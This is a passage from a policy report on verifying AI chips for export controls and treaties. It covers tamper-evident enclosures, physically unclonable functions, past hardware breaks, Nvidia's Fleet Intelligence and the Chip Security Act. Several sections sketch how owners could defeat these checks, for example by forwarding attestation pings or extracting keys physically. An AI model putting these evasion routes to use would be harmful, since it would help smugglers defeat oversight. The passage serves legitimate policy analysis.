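2. It measures the capacitances across the mesh and calculates a key from them.
3. It uses the key to decrypt the firmware of the device inside.
4. When the power goes off, the key disappears. Nobody can steal it from storage, because the device never stored it.

If someone has damaged the envelope in the meantime, the capacitances are different and the calculation gives the wrong key. When the Fraunhofer team drilled through a prototype with a 0.3 mm drill, the data inside became unreadable. A component like this, which turns manufacturing differences into a secret, is called a physically unclonable function (PUF).

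In 2018 the team still had to work out how to mass-produce the envelope. A follow-up paper, *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, describes a replacement cover made from ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can already produce. The tests included 115 covers, and the designers aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of the FIPS standard, one level below IBM's.

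Petrie and Aarne see two difficulties in using a PUF to enforce rules on an AI chip. Calculating the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure would still need active sensors while the chip is running. Losing the key also hurts an owner only if the chip can't work without the data the key unlocks. If that data is the firmware and one employee of the manufacturer leaks it, every owner who opens an enclosure can load the leaked copy. The enclosure is therefore better at protecting secrets than at preventing use of the chip.

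Tamper-evident seals are simpler because they need neither a battery nor a way to destroy anything. An inspector compares the seal with a record of how it looked at the last visit. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could fairly easily adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use, and most already have such cameras.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

These designs come from small devices that run cool and that nobody expects to repair. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware security research concerns smart cards and low-power controllers, and that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on AI training chips.

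Heat is the most obvious difference. A standard server slot supplies at most 75 watts to a card like IBM's 4765, while Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A mesh between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, air or liquid has to get in and out without leaving a gap for a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that releases its heat at the enclosure wall.

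The enclosure must also let data through, and an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory alone. Data that crosses the boundary has to be encrypted, so a larger enclosure has less to encrypt because it can keep more of the traffic inside. Designers could put the boundary around one chip, a server tray, a rack or a data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit a particular chip closely, but one successful break-in exposes more chips.

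Repairs also favour small enclosures. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, a single chip has about a 2% chance of needing replacement within five years. For a sealed rack of 72 chips, the chance that at least one needs replacing is

1 − (1 − 0.0045)<sup>72 × 5</sup>,

or about 80%. The rack also has pumps, cables and power supplies that can fail. The owner could include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place, which would be easier in a rack where every chip connects to central switches than in a grid where each one passes data to its neighbours. Otherwise, technicians would have to open most of the racks at some point, and inspectors would have to watch them or reseal the racks afterwards.

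An enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering has to be much more reliable than one that alerts an inspector, because some alarms will be false. If each enclosure wrongly detected tampering once in a hundred years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. Staff could perhaps restore erased keys under supervision, but destroying the chips would cost the owner $30 million a year at $30,000 a chip. That is about 1% of the cluster's price, not counting the interrupted training runs.

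An outsider might also try to set off the tamper detector deliberately. Petrie and colleagues would keep the detector completely separate from FlexHEG's guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the destruction over a network.

### Which obstacles may be permanent

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security hardware in AI chips. They regard the first two below as current or historical problems and the other four as inherent. Even the inherent ones leave engineers plenty to do:

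| Obstacle | What engineers could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Fix known flaws and learn from the devices that have held | Unknown flaws |
| Poor security practices | Invite outside attackers; add a dedicated security module | Little, if chipmakers will pay for it |
| Trade-offs between performance and security | Put the security functions in a small separate part | Some cost in speed, space or time to market |
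| Untrusted supply chain | Disclose designs; take samples apart and scan them | Doubt about a well-hidden back door |
| Untrusted surroundings | Use enclosures, cameras and seals | The owner's physical possession of the chip |
| Hardware that nobody can update | Put more functions in updatable firmware | Flaws that only a new chip can fix |

Poor security practices should be the easiest problem to fix. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia stated that it had no bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. An owner who unlocked 10,000 H100s would gain the use of about $300 million of hardware, so someone who found a way to unlock them could probably sell the method for far more than a bounty.

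AI chips such as Nvidia's also lack a region devoted entirely to security, according to Baker and colleagues. They handle security on a processor that has other duties, which makes it more complicated and harder to check. Adding a dedicated module is ordinary engineering, but it takes up chip space and testing time, and chipmakers compete on speed and release date. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. A law that applied to every chipmaker could reduce this pressure, since no company would lose ground to a domestic rival.

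The supply chain is a harder problem, particularly between the United States and China. A government that distrusts the designer would first need to see the design, then confirm that the finished chips match it, and then check that the design has no back door. To confirm that a chip matches the design, technicians could remove its layers one at a time and photograph each under an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but technicians could speed up the work by using a different copy of the chip for each layer, or by examining only the security module.

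The third step may never be complete. Mathematical proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw in a small design, but they take a lot of work and are hard to extend to a complex chip. The designer also normally holds the key that signs firmware updates, so a treaty would have to remove or share that power. A verifier would then rely on a small, thoroughly checked part of a chip it otherwise doesn't trust.

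If a flaw can't be repaired, the only way to remove it is to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and chipmakers have sold many more since. Keeping more functions in firmware would make more flaws repairable, but it would also give an attacker more to change. Routine chip replacement helps a little. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years and that new generations arrive every two, so attackers might have to start again regularly. But if old chips remain useful, a violator can keep using the ones it has learned to unlock.

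Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have unfixable flaws that let owners circumvent them. Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them mainly for security. But they have to infer a chip's activity from outside, which is less precise and still involves unsolved problems. On-chip functions could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, so Baker and colleagues include both approaches among their layers of verification. They acknowledge that dedicated security devices also have a poor record. But an open design might attract more testing. One interviewee described a laboratory that does about 90% of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its makers are more willing to respond.

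### How fielded devices have held up

Certified security modules appear to have the best record. Petrie and Aarne report no public break of the level 4 devices that IBM and Private Machines now sell, although someone broke an older IBM module. In the best-known case, from 2001, Cambridge researchers got keys out of IBM's 4758 through a software flaw, without defeating its enclosure.

One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every security module they could get. This is hard to reconcile with the public record, which shows no break of a level 4 device. The expert may have meant less protected modules or unpublished results, and a government that broke a level 4 device would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of a public break is therefore only modest evidence that these devices would stop a state. Certification doesn't guarantee security either.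 In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component.

Game console makers have a longer record of trying to protect their hardware from its owners. Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, and about four years later hackers showed they could sign their own software for it. Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017, and 13 months later researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of its Nvidia chip, which Nintendo couldn't repair in consoles it had already sold. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, went more than ten years without a public method for running copied games.

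Owners commonly got around the iPhone's software restrictions in the early to mid-2010s, but Baker and colleagues cite a later assessment that publicly known methods work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. The iPhone and the Xbox show that a company can make a mass-market device very hard for its owner to unlock if it controls both the hardware and the software and keeps working on them. But the iPhone's security depends heavily on updates, which most phone owners want. A chip owner trying to escape a restriction would refuse updates unless the chip stopped working without them.

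Confidential computing on servers has a worse record. Intel introduced its first version, SGX, in 2015, and researchers later found many vulnerabilities in it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust products. That number partly reflects how hard people were looking, since Intel found many of the vulnerabilities itself. Also, not every vulnerability leads to a practical attack.

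The attacks published in 2025 are more relevant to chip governance because they used physical access, which a chip's owner has. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from the Intel processors that supported confidential computing at the time, and let an attacker present a valid attestation report from a different Nvidia GPU. The researchers said their equipment cost under $1,000.

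This result is consistent with the manufacturers' promises, which generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks from what confidential computing is meant to stop. Ansari quotes a RAND report saying that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." But a regulator would have to account for such attacks, and $1,000 is very little compared with the price of a server full of AI chips. An owner with modest means, not just a state, could therefore defeat a scheme that relied on these servers' attestation reports alone.

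Newer hardware may close some of these gaps. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, which should make it harder to read or change data between packages. But encryption doesn't guarantee that the data is safe, since the TEE.fail attack worked on encrypted memory. An independent team would have to test a similar attack on a Vera Rubin rack to find out whether it resists one.

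Starting in the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested well over a hundred kinds of tamper-indicating seal and found that one person could defeat most of them within minutes using cheap tools. Many were ordinary commercial seals for cargo or storerooms, so a seal designed for a treaty may perform better. Johnston also found that inspectors who know what a defeated seal looks like notice far more than those who only check that the seal is still there.

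### Enclosures made for AI chips

At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to adapt these ideas to AI hardware. It says it develops enclosures that would stop an owner from extracting data, stealing a model or disabling a governance mechanism. In a job notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. The notice also advertised for engineers to design and prototype tamper-detection hardware, so the company still had development work to do. TamperSec doesn't appear to have published an independent test.

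A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered what an enclosure should do when it detects an intruder. The speakers developed and tested a way to make a GPU destroy itself using products that anyone can buy. They presented it as practical and ready to use, including for chips that a manufacturer packages with a tamper sensor before shipping. Destroying a GPU on command is probably the easier part. A complete enclosure also has to detect a skilled intruder in time and avoid destroying chips by mistake, perhaps over years of heat, vibration and maintenance.

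These are at best laboratory prototypes on the ladder of evidence described earlier. The next step would be to give an independent laboratory several finished units, the design documents, and enough time and money to break a few. The laboratory should report how much it cost to break the first chip and how much each further chip would cost. Petrie and Aarne say that the cost of each further chip is difficult to estimate even for the best existing enclosures, though it may be the more important number for policy.

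Earlier smuggling deals suggest how much unlocking each chip would have to cost to deter buyers. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, the buyers paid about 28% more than the manufacturer's price, which would add over $8,000 to the price of a $30,000 chip. If a laboratory could unlock each additional chip for $2,000, buyers like these would probably pay it, however expensive the first one was to unlock. If unlocking cost $30,000 a chip, it would double the price, and renting chips abroad or buying from Huawei would look more attractive.

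### Can inspectors rely on broken seals?

Most assessments advise against relying on an AI chip to keep out a determined state. Petrie and Aarne, who favour enclosures, say that states can probably compromise even the best enclosures available today. Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG devices to resist states eventually, but expect that early versions won't.

The evidence for this pessimism is mostly indirect, because nobody has published the result of a state laboratory attacking a level 4 module, let alone an enclosed AI chip. The argument is that students and hobbyists have broken many devices on small budgets, that states have far better equipment, and that AI chips are harder to protect than the devices that have resisted attack. The successes of the Xbox and the iPhone suggest that a serious effort could protect AI chips better than they are protected now, but they don't show that the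 chips could withstand a government that made unlocking them a national priority. A treaty that would collapse if one side secretly unlocked its chips shouldn't depend on the chips withstanding such an attack.

The proposed alternative is to make attacks leave evidence and send inspectors to look for it. Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and CNAS all think this could be enough in some settings. The enclosure doesn't have to withstand a laboratory's attacks for months, and inspectors can replace a seal design that turns out to be weak without replacing the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that even if one person can defeat an old seal, it would be difficult to do so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips.

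The seal tests show how much inspection depends on recognising tampering. When an owner has altered 1% of its chips, the sample of 299 calculated earlier is enough only if inspectors recognise every altered chip. If they recognise only one in twenty, they need a sample of about 6,000. A treaty body would therefore have to test its inspectors on skilfully altered hardware to know how many chips they should check.

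Sampling also assumes that a violator has to alter many chips. A smuggler who moves 10,000 chips does need a copied key for each one to pass location checks, but an owner might need to alter only a few chips to falsify workload reports. The borrowed reports in the TEE.fail attack suggest that one compromised chip can produce reports for work done on other machines. If one chip among 100,000 is altered, a sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by requiring reports that cover all of every registered chip's time, so that a chip producing reports for another machine couldn't also report its own work.

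Some attacks leave no sign of tampering on the chip. If an owner can get a key by measuring the chip from outside, an inspector who examines it later will find it intact. The seal would have to go around the server or rack, where it would show that someone had come close enough to take the measurements. Cameras would also help show this. A back door added during manufacture would leave no sign of tampering either, so inspectors would have to take new chips apart to look for it. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so a whistleblower might reveal the back door before inspectors found it.

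With these additions, tamper evidence seems achievable for data centres whose owners have agreed to regular inspections. Engineers could build most of it from existing parts, and a trial could measure its weaknesses. Only tamper resistance can help with smuggled chips that no inspector will ever see, and realistically it can only raise the smuggler's costs. Scher and Thiergart observe that greater access can often make up for immature technology. A state that doesn't trust its rival's chips would have to ask for more inspectors, more cameras and more time inside the rival's data centres, and the rival might refuse.

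## What has been deployed, and why no full regime exists

Export officials will soon audit some foreign data centres with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a reporting system that has no seals and runs on machines the customer controls. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for looking after hardware, and within a year made it compulsory for some customers. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of check against diversion on exported advanced AI chips. Both fall far short of the regimes that CNAS or FlexHEG's designers had in mind.

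### How Fleet Intelligence works

A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. According to the technical description Nvidia published in May 2026, when it opened the service to all its data-centre customers, the agent can only read data, not change the machine's settings. It collects readings such as power, temperature, utilisation and hardware errors, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, for its whole fleet or one site. The service is free, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so customers can see what it sends.

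The agent also checks each GPU with Nvidia's attestation service once a day, or whenever the customer asks. This check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but doesn't attest them, so an auditor checking an H100 has only the agent's report of which chip is in the server.

Attestation doesn't show where a chip is, and Nvidia's description doesn't explain how Fleet Intelligence finds out. It mentions "compute zones", groups of servers that customers have enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, so customers may have entered some of the location data themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites earlier reports that the software estimates location from network delays and the GPU's readings. TecnoAndroid noted that when Nvidia announced the new requirement in November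 2026, it still hadn't said how it would verify locations during an audit.

If Nvidia's service times only the agent, a server in Singapore could pass the timing check and forward the daily attestation request to a GPU in Shenzhen. The study that located a B200 to within 44 km had the same gap. Nvidia may already have closed this gap in its service, but outsiders can't tell from what it has published.

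An owner could also leave the agent off some servers. A company with 1,000 GPUs could install the agent on 800 of them and sell the rest, and the dashboard would show a healthy fleet of 800. Nvidia could notice this by comparing enrolments with its sales records, if it sold the GPUs directly to the company that runs the servers.

### From an option to a requirement

The first version of Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to be much use against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. Nvidia stressed that the software couldn't disable a GPU or change how it behaved.

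Nvidia then used its partner programme to put pressure on customers. Bloomberg reported, via Tom's Hardware, that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. At that stage it was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol too, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

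On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's first interview with congressional committees about chip diversion, Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. These cloud companies, which specialise in renting out GPUs, will have to use Fleet Intelligence to prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS will use the records in audits. Nvidia also said that it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips were still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

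This requirement would have applied to a company like Megaspeed, but not to most of the other buyers C4ADS traced, such as traders in Vietnam and India or universities that bought a few chips through resellers. A smuggler could also avoid it by posing as a manufacturer that wants servers for its own use.

It isn't clear what happens to a neocloud that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty, and TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no start date. The obvious penalty would be for Nvidia to stop selling to the company, but that would deter only companies that want more chips.

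### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*. That is equal to only about 2.5% of the nearly 4 million GPUs Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in 2023 alone, and it has sold many more since.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 diverted H100-equivalents was about 3% of all AI compute, which implies a rough world total of 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if the GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers are on average two and a half times as fast as an H100, they make up only about 1% of that total. Their share of Nvidia's chips alone would be somewhat higher, because the total includes other makers' chips, but counting the chips that Nvidia sold in 2026 would lower it. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of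 chips diverted to China, 466,000, is more than four times the number that Fleet Intelligence covers.

The new requirement should raise coverage, though Nvidia hasn't said how many of its GPUs are in foreign neoclouds. The 100,000 may also include many GPUs in the United States, where diversion is less of a concern.

Fleet Intelligence is a large deployment, but its value as evidence for chip governance is limited because no independent team appears to have reported trying to fool it. Nvidia also hasn't published how often the system places a chip in the wrong country or loses contact with one that is working normally. The system has no tamper-resistant hardware to protect the server from its owner. It also can't restrict a chip, so someone who has moved a GPU to China and disconnected it can keep using it.

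The deployment could still produce the first useful figures on how often honest owners fail location checks. Regulators could estimate this false-alarm rate if Nvidia published the share of enrolled GPUs that fail a check each week and what its staff found when they visited the sites.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release by the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga. Supporters presented the bill as part of President Trump's policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it would implement the location verification in Trump's AI Action Plan. In June, Huizenga offered a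 version as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The bill gained momentum in November, when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his relationship with Megaspeed's Alice Huang. He returned 11 days later with Trump's support. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan push to put chip restrictions in the defence bill. On 4 December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, and that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had given it the day before. Negotiators expected to release the final package within days, but Congress still had to pass it.

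Eastland's sources said the text had changed little in these negotiations, so the June amendment is probably a fair guide to it. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The term covers more than functions on a chip:

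- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern.

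The "attestations" in the bill are promises made by companies, not reports signed by a chip. An American company can use this option only if it certifies that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could therefore carry out the Act without adding a function to any chip. It could also vary the requirements by region and company, depending on the risk of diversion.

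The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, or geofencing that would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It also doesn't require physical changes to hardware for location verification. This isn't quite a ban, and Commerce might still try to require such features under its other export-control powers. The bill exempts chips in the United States, as well as manufacturers such as TSMC unless they also designed the chip.

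The requirement would apply to chips already abroad only when someone re-exports them or transfers them to another user. Commerce could check the location of any exported chip and keep a register of each chip's location and user, but the bill doesn't require it to do either.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadlines in the June text would fall as follows:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
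|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules and first mechanisms take effect | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms, including tamper protection | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

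The original bill, from May 2025, would have required the first mechanisms sooner, after 180 days (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman claims no legal expertise, but also makes a sound technical criticism of the audits. The bill calls them "periodic", and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move or borrow chips before they arrive. Commerce could fix this in its rules by making some visits random.

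The text has also become weaker since the committee vote. The March version, which Rehman quotes, required the final rules to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June version, the rules "may" include this duty. Without it, a chip could stop replying and only the company running the check would know. The March version also required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June version ties verification to Commerce's own recommendations.

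Commerce would have few people to do this work. In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to require ten more staff and $12 million by 2031. That would pay for writing rules, processing licences and preparing reports, but not for a landmark network, so the companies would presumably have to run the checks themselves.

### "Potentially infeasible" or "of course we can do this"

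The lawmakers who wrote the bill said in May 2025 that the technology already existed. According to former staffers who spoke to the news site Semafor, Nvidia told congressional staff that year that locating its chips would require entirely new technology, and that the tracking would be easy to spoof even then. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Semafor's report. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, came out against the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

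Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives never put anything in writing and that Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Foster also said he hadn't asked why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

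None of these witnesses is neutral. Foster wants the bill to pass, the association wanted to stop it, and the former staffers are anonymous. Nvidia's products are better evidence. After launching Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether this would work against smuggling. Nvidia, a member of the association, was therefore already offering customers an optional way to locate their chips when the association wrote its letter.

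The bill's other options make "infeasible" even harder to defend. Auditors have long counted equipment, and a company can sign a statement without new technology. The association may have meant that this would be impractical for millions of chips, which is a more reasonable objection.

The description "untested" is better supported, because nobody has published a trial of location checks on AI chips in which the owner tries to cheat. Nvidia's alleged warning about spoofing therefore deserves a proper test. The two accounts may be compatible, if Nvidia's engineers told Foster that they could report a chip's location and its lobbyists told the staffers that a smuggler could falsify it. The bill doesn't settle the matter, because it calls for "reliable verification" without specifying how often a mechanism may be wrong.

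Infobae reports that Foster plans to go further next year, with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would check its licence before connecting. This is much closer to the operating licences that Petrie designed, and Foster's account doesn't suggest that Nvidia called those feasible. His party will control both houses of Congress from January, which should help him, but he will have to win over colleagues who have just written into the Chip Security Act that it doesn't call for kill switches.

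### Why nobody has gone further

Chipmakers have had little to gain from policing their customers. In January 2026, officials drafting the terms for selling H200s to China wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called this a deal-killer, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of a Semafor report. Nvidia also wanted officials to vet only buyers of tens of thousands of chips, instead of anyone buying more than a few thousand. A chipmaker that adds checks on its own also risks losing buyers to one that doesn't, which is an argument for a law that applies to all of them.

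Nvidia's reversal suggests that incentives were the main obstacle to location reporting. The New York Times published its first story about the Huang affair on 29 October 2026, and Nvidia announced the compulsory scheme 32 days later, using software that had been on general release since May. Incentives are a weaker explanation for the lack of workload meters or tamper-proof enclosures, because nobody has a finished version that a chipmaker could adopt. Still, engineers might have made more progress on them if a large customer had wanted to buy one.

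China's objections have also discouraged chipmakers. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but the episode showed that even a proposal in Congress could damage its sales.

This objection matters much less for export controls than it did in 2025. A check on chips in Malaysia doesn't need Beijing's consent, and Nvidia has less Chinese business to protect. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. But China's objection could be decisive for a treaty, because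 its government would have to accept reports signed with keys that an American company certifies.

Friendlier governments may share this concern to a lesser degree. The Chip Security Act requires Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders.

Nobody has set a standard or appointed an independent verifier, either. Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their keys, runs the attestation service and earns money from the customers the system is supposed to expose. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg has reported that Nvidia gave BIS an incomplete account of its business with Megaspeed in 2025. If that is right, regulators have good reason to want the raw results instead of the company's summary. BIS could get them by running its own landmark servers and checking the signatures itself. It would also need to decide how close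 a reply must be, how many failures to tolerate and how soon a company must explain them. This would cost little compared with designing a chip, but BIS can't choose sensible limits until someone measures the error rates.

More basically, an international regime has no rule to enforce, because no treaty limits how states train AI models. Until governments agree on what to limit, engineers don't know whether a workload check has to recognise all training or only runs above a certain size. Harack and colleagues thought that states could verify a range of rules after five years of serious effort, so a treaty might have to come into force before anyone could fully check compliance with it.

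### How long new chips would take to spread

Software like Fleet Intelligence can work with chips that customers already own. A mechanism that needs new silicon has to wait for chipmakers to design the chips and then for data centres to buy them. CNAS forecast in January 2024 that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take about four more years to become widespread. The 18-month mark has passed without a finished product, probably because nobody made the effort the forecast assumed. By CNAS's estimates, if a serious programme began in January 2027, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and January 2031 and become widespread between mid-2032 and January 2035.

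A simple model shows what "widespread" might mean. Suppose that owners retire a fraction *r* of the old chips each year, that the total number of chips in use grows by a fraction *g*, and that every new chip has the mechanism. After *t* years, the share of chips without it is

((1 − *r*) / (1 + *g*))<sup>*t*</sup>.

The table assumes that owners retire 20% of the old chips a year. The total stays constant in one column and grows by 50% a year in another.

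| Years since new chips arrived | If development takes 18 months | If it takes 4 years | Covered, constant total | Covered, total growing 50% a year | Old chips left out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mid-2028 | January 2031 | 0% | 0% | 10 million |
| 2 | Mid-2030 | January 2033 | 36% | 72% | 6.4 million |
| 4 | Mid-2032 | January 2035 | 59% | 92% | 4.1 million |
| 6 | Mid-2034 | January 2037 | 74% | 98% | 2.6 million |

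After CNAS's four years, coverage is therefore between 59% and 92%, depending on growth. Even without growth, coverage would reach 80% in four years if owners replaced chips faster, retiring a third of the remaining old ones each year, in line with the three-year life that O'Gara and colleagues assume.

The last column is more worrying, because growth raises the share of protected chips without removing any of the old ones, and a violator will choose the old ones. At 92% coverage, 4.1 million unprotected chips would still be in use, enough for 41 clusters of 100,000. Slow development makes this worse, because chipmakers keep selling unprotected chips in the meantime. If the total grows by 50% a year, taking four years instead of 18 months would leave about 2.8 times as many unprotected chips at the start.

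How much these chips matter depends on the regime's purpose. If the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, a frontier run will need 256 times as much after four years. A cluster of old chips that could train a frontier model when the new chips arrived would then have less than half a percent of the computing power needed, so old chips would soon be of little use for overtaking the leaders. But the cluster could still train a model as capable as the one it could train four years earlier, and probably a better one, since algorithms keep improving. A regime meant to stop particular dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore have to deal with the old chips for much longer.

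The Chip Security Act avoids the delay for location checks by not requiring hardware changes, so its first mechanisms will run on chips that weren't designed to resist tampering by their owners. The Act addresses stronger protection only in the second round of its timetable, when Commerce must assess methods of preventing tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. Even if Commerce took all the time the Act allows and required a new security module in December 2030, chipmakers would need to have started designing it years earlier.

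### Is the opportunity closing?

Some people think governments should act soon because the supply of AI chips won't stay as concentrated as it is now. A rule that binds Nvidia and TSMC currently covers most of the world's advanced chips. If a mechanism takes until 2035 to become widespread and other suppliers have grown by then, it may cover only part of the market.

Large American technology companies are designing their own chips, which reduces Nvidia's control over the market. But these companies rely on outside factories and are subject to American law. A chip-based regime would have to handle more kinds of firmware and more root certificates, which would add work but wouldn't give violators a way to avoid the rules.

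Chinese production is the main threat to the regime's coverage, because no American rule will put a reporting function on Huawei's chips. The Match Act, the third bill in the defence package, is meant to slow Chinese chipmaking by restricting the tools that companies such as ASML can sell. Negotiators have softened it a little. Eastland reports that an earlier version would have stopped those companies from servicing some machines already in use, while the current one would allow it with American permission.

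The Chip Security Act also lets Commerce waive the requirements if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers can't deal with the volume of foreign chips that lack the required mechanisms. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. If Huawei began selling large numbers of chips in South-East Asia, Nvidia would have a strong case for a waiver.

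Timing is a particular problem for hardware mechanisms, which could take as long to develop as China needs to become a serious exporter of AI chips. Rushing them is also risky, because a flaw in a chip's permanent code can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and unpopular restrictions could send buyers to Huawei sooner. Chipmakers could save several years by putting a dedicated security module in their next designs before governments agree on what it should do. Customers would then have to accept a module whose future rules nobody yet knows, and China's regulator suspected something similar of the H20.
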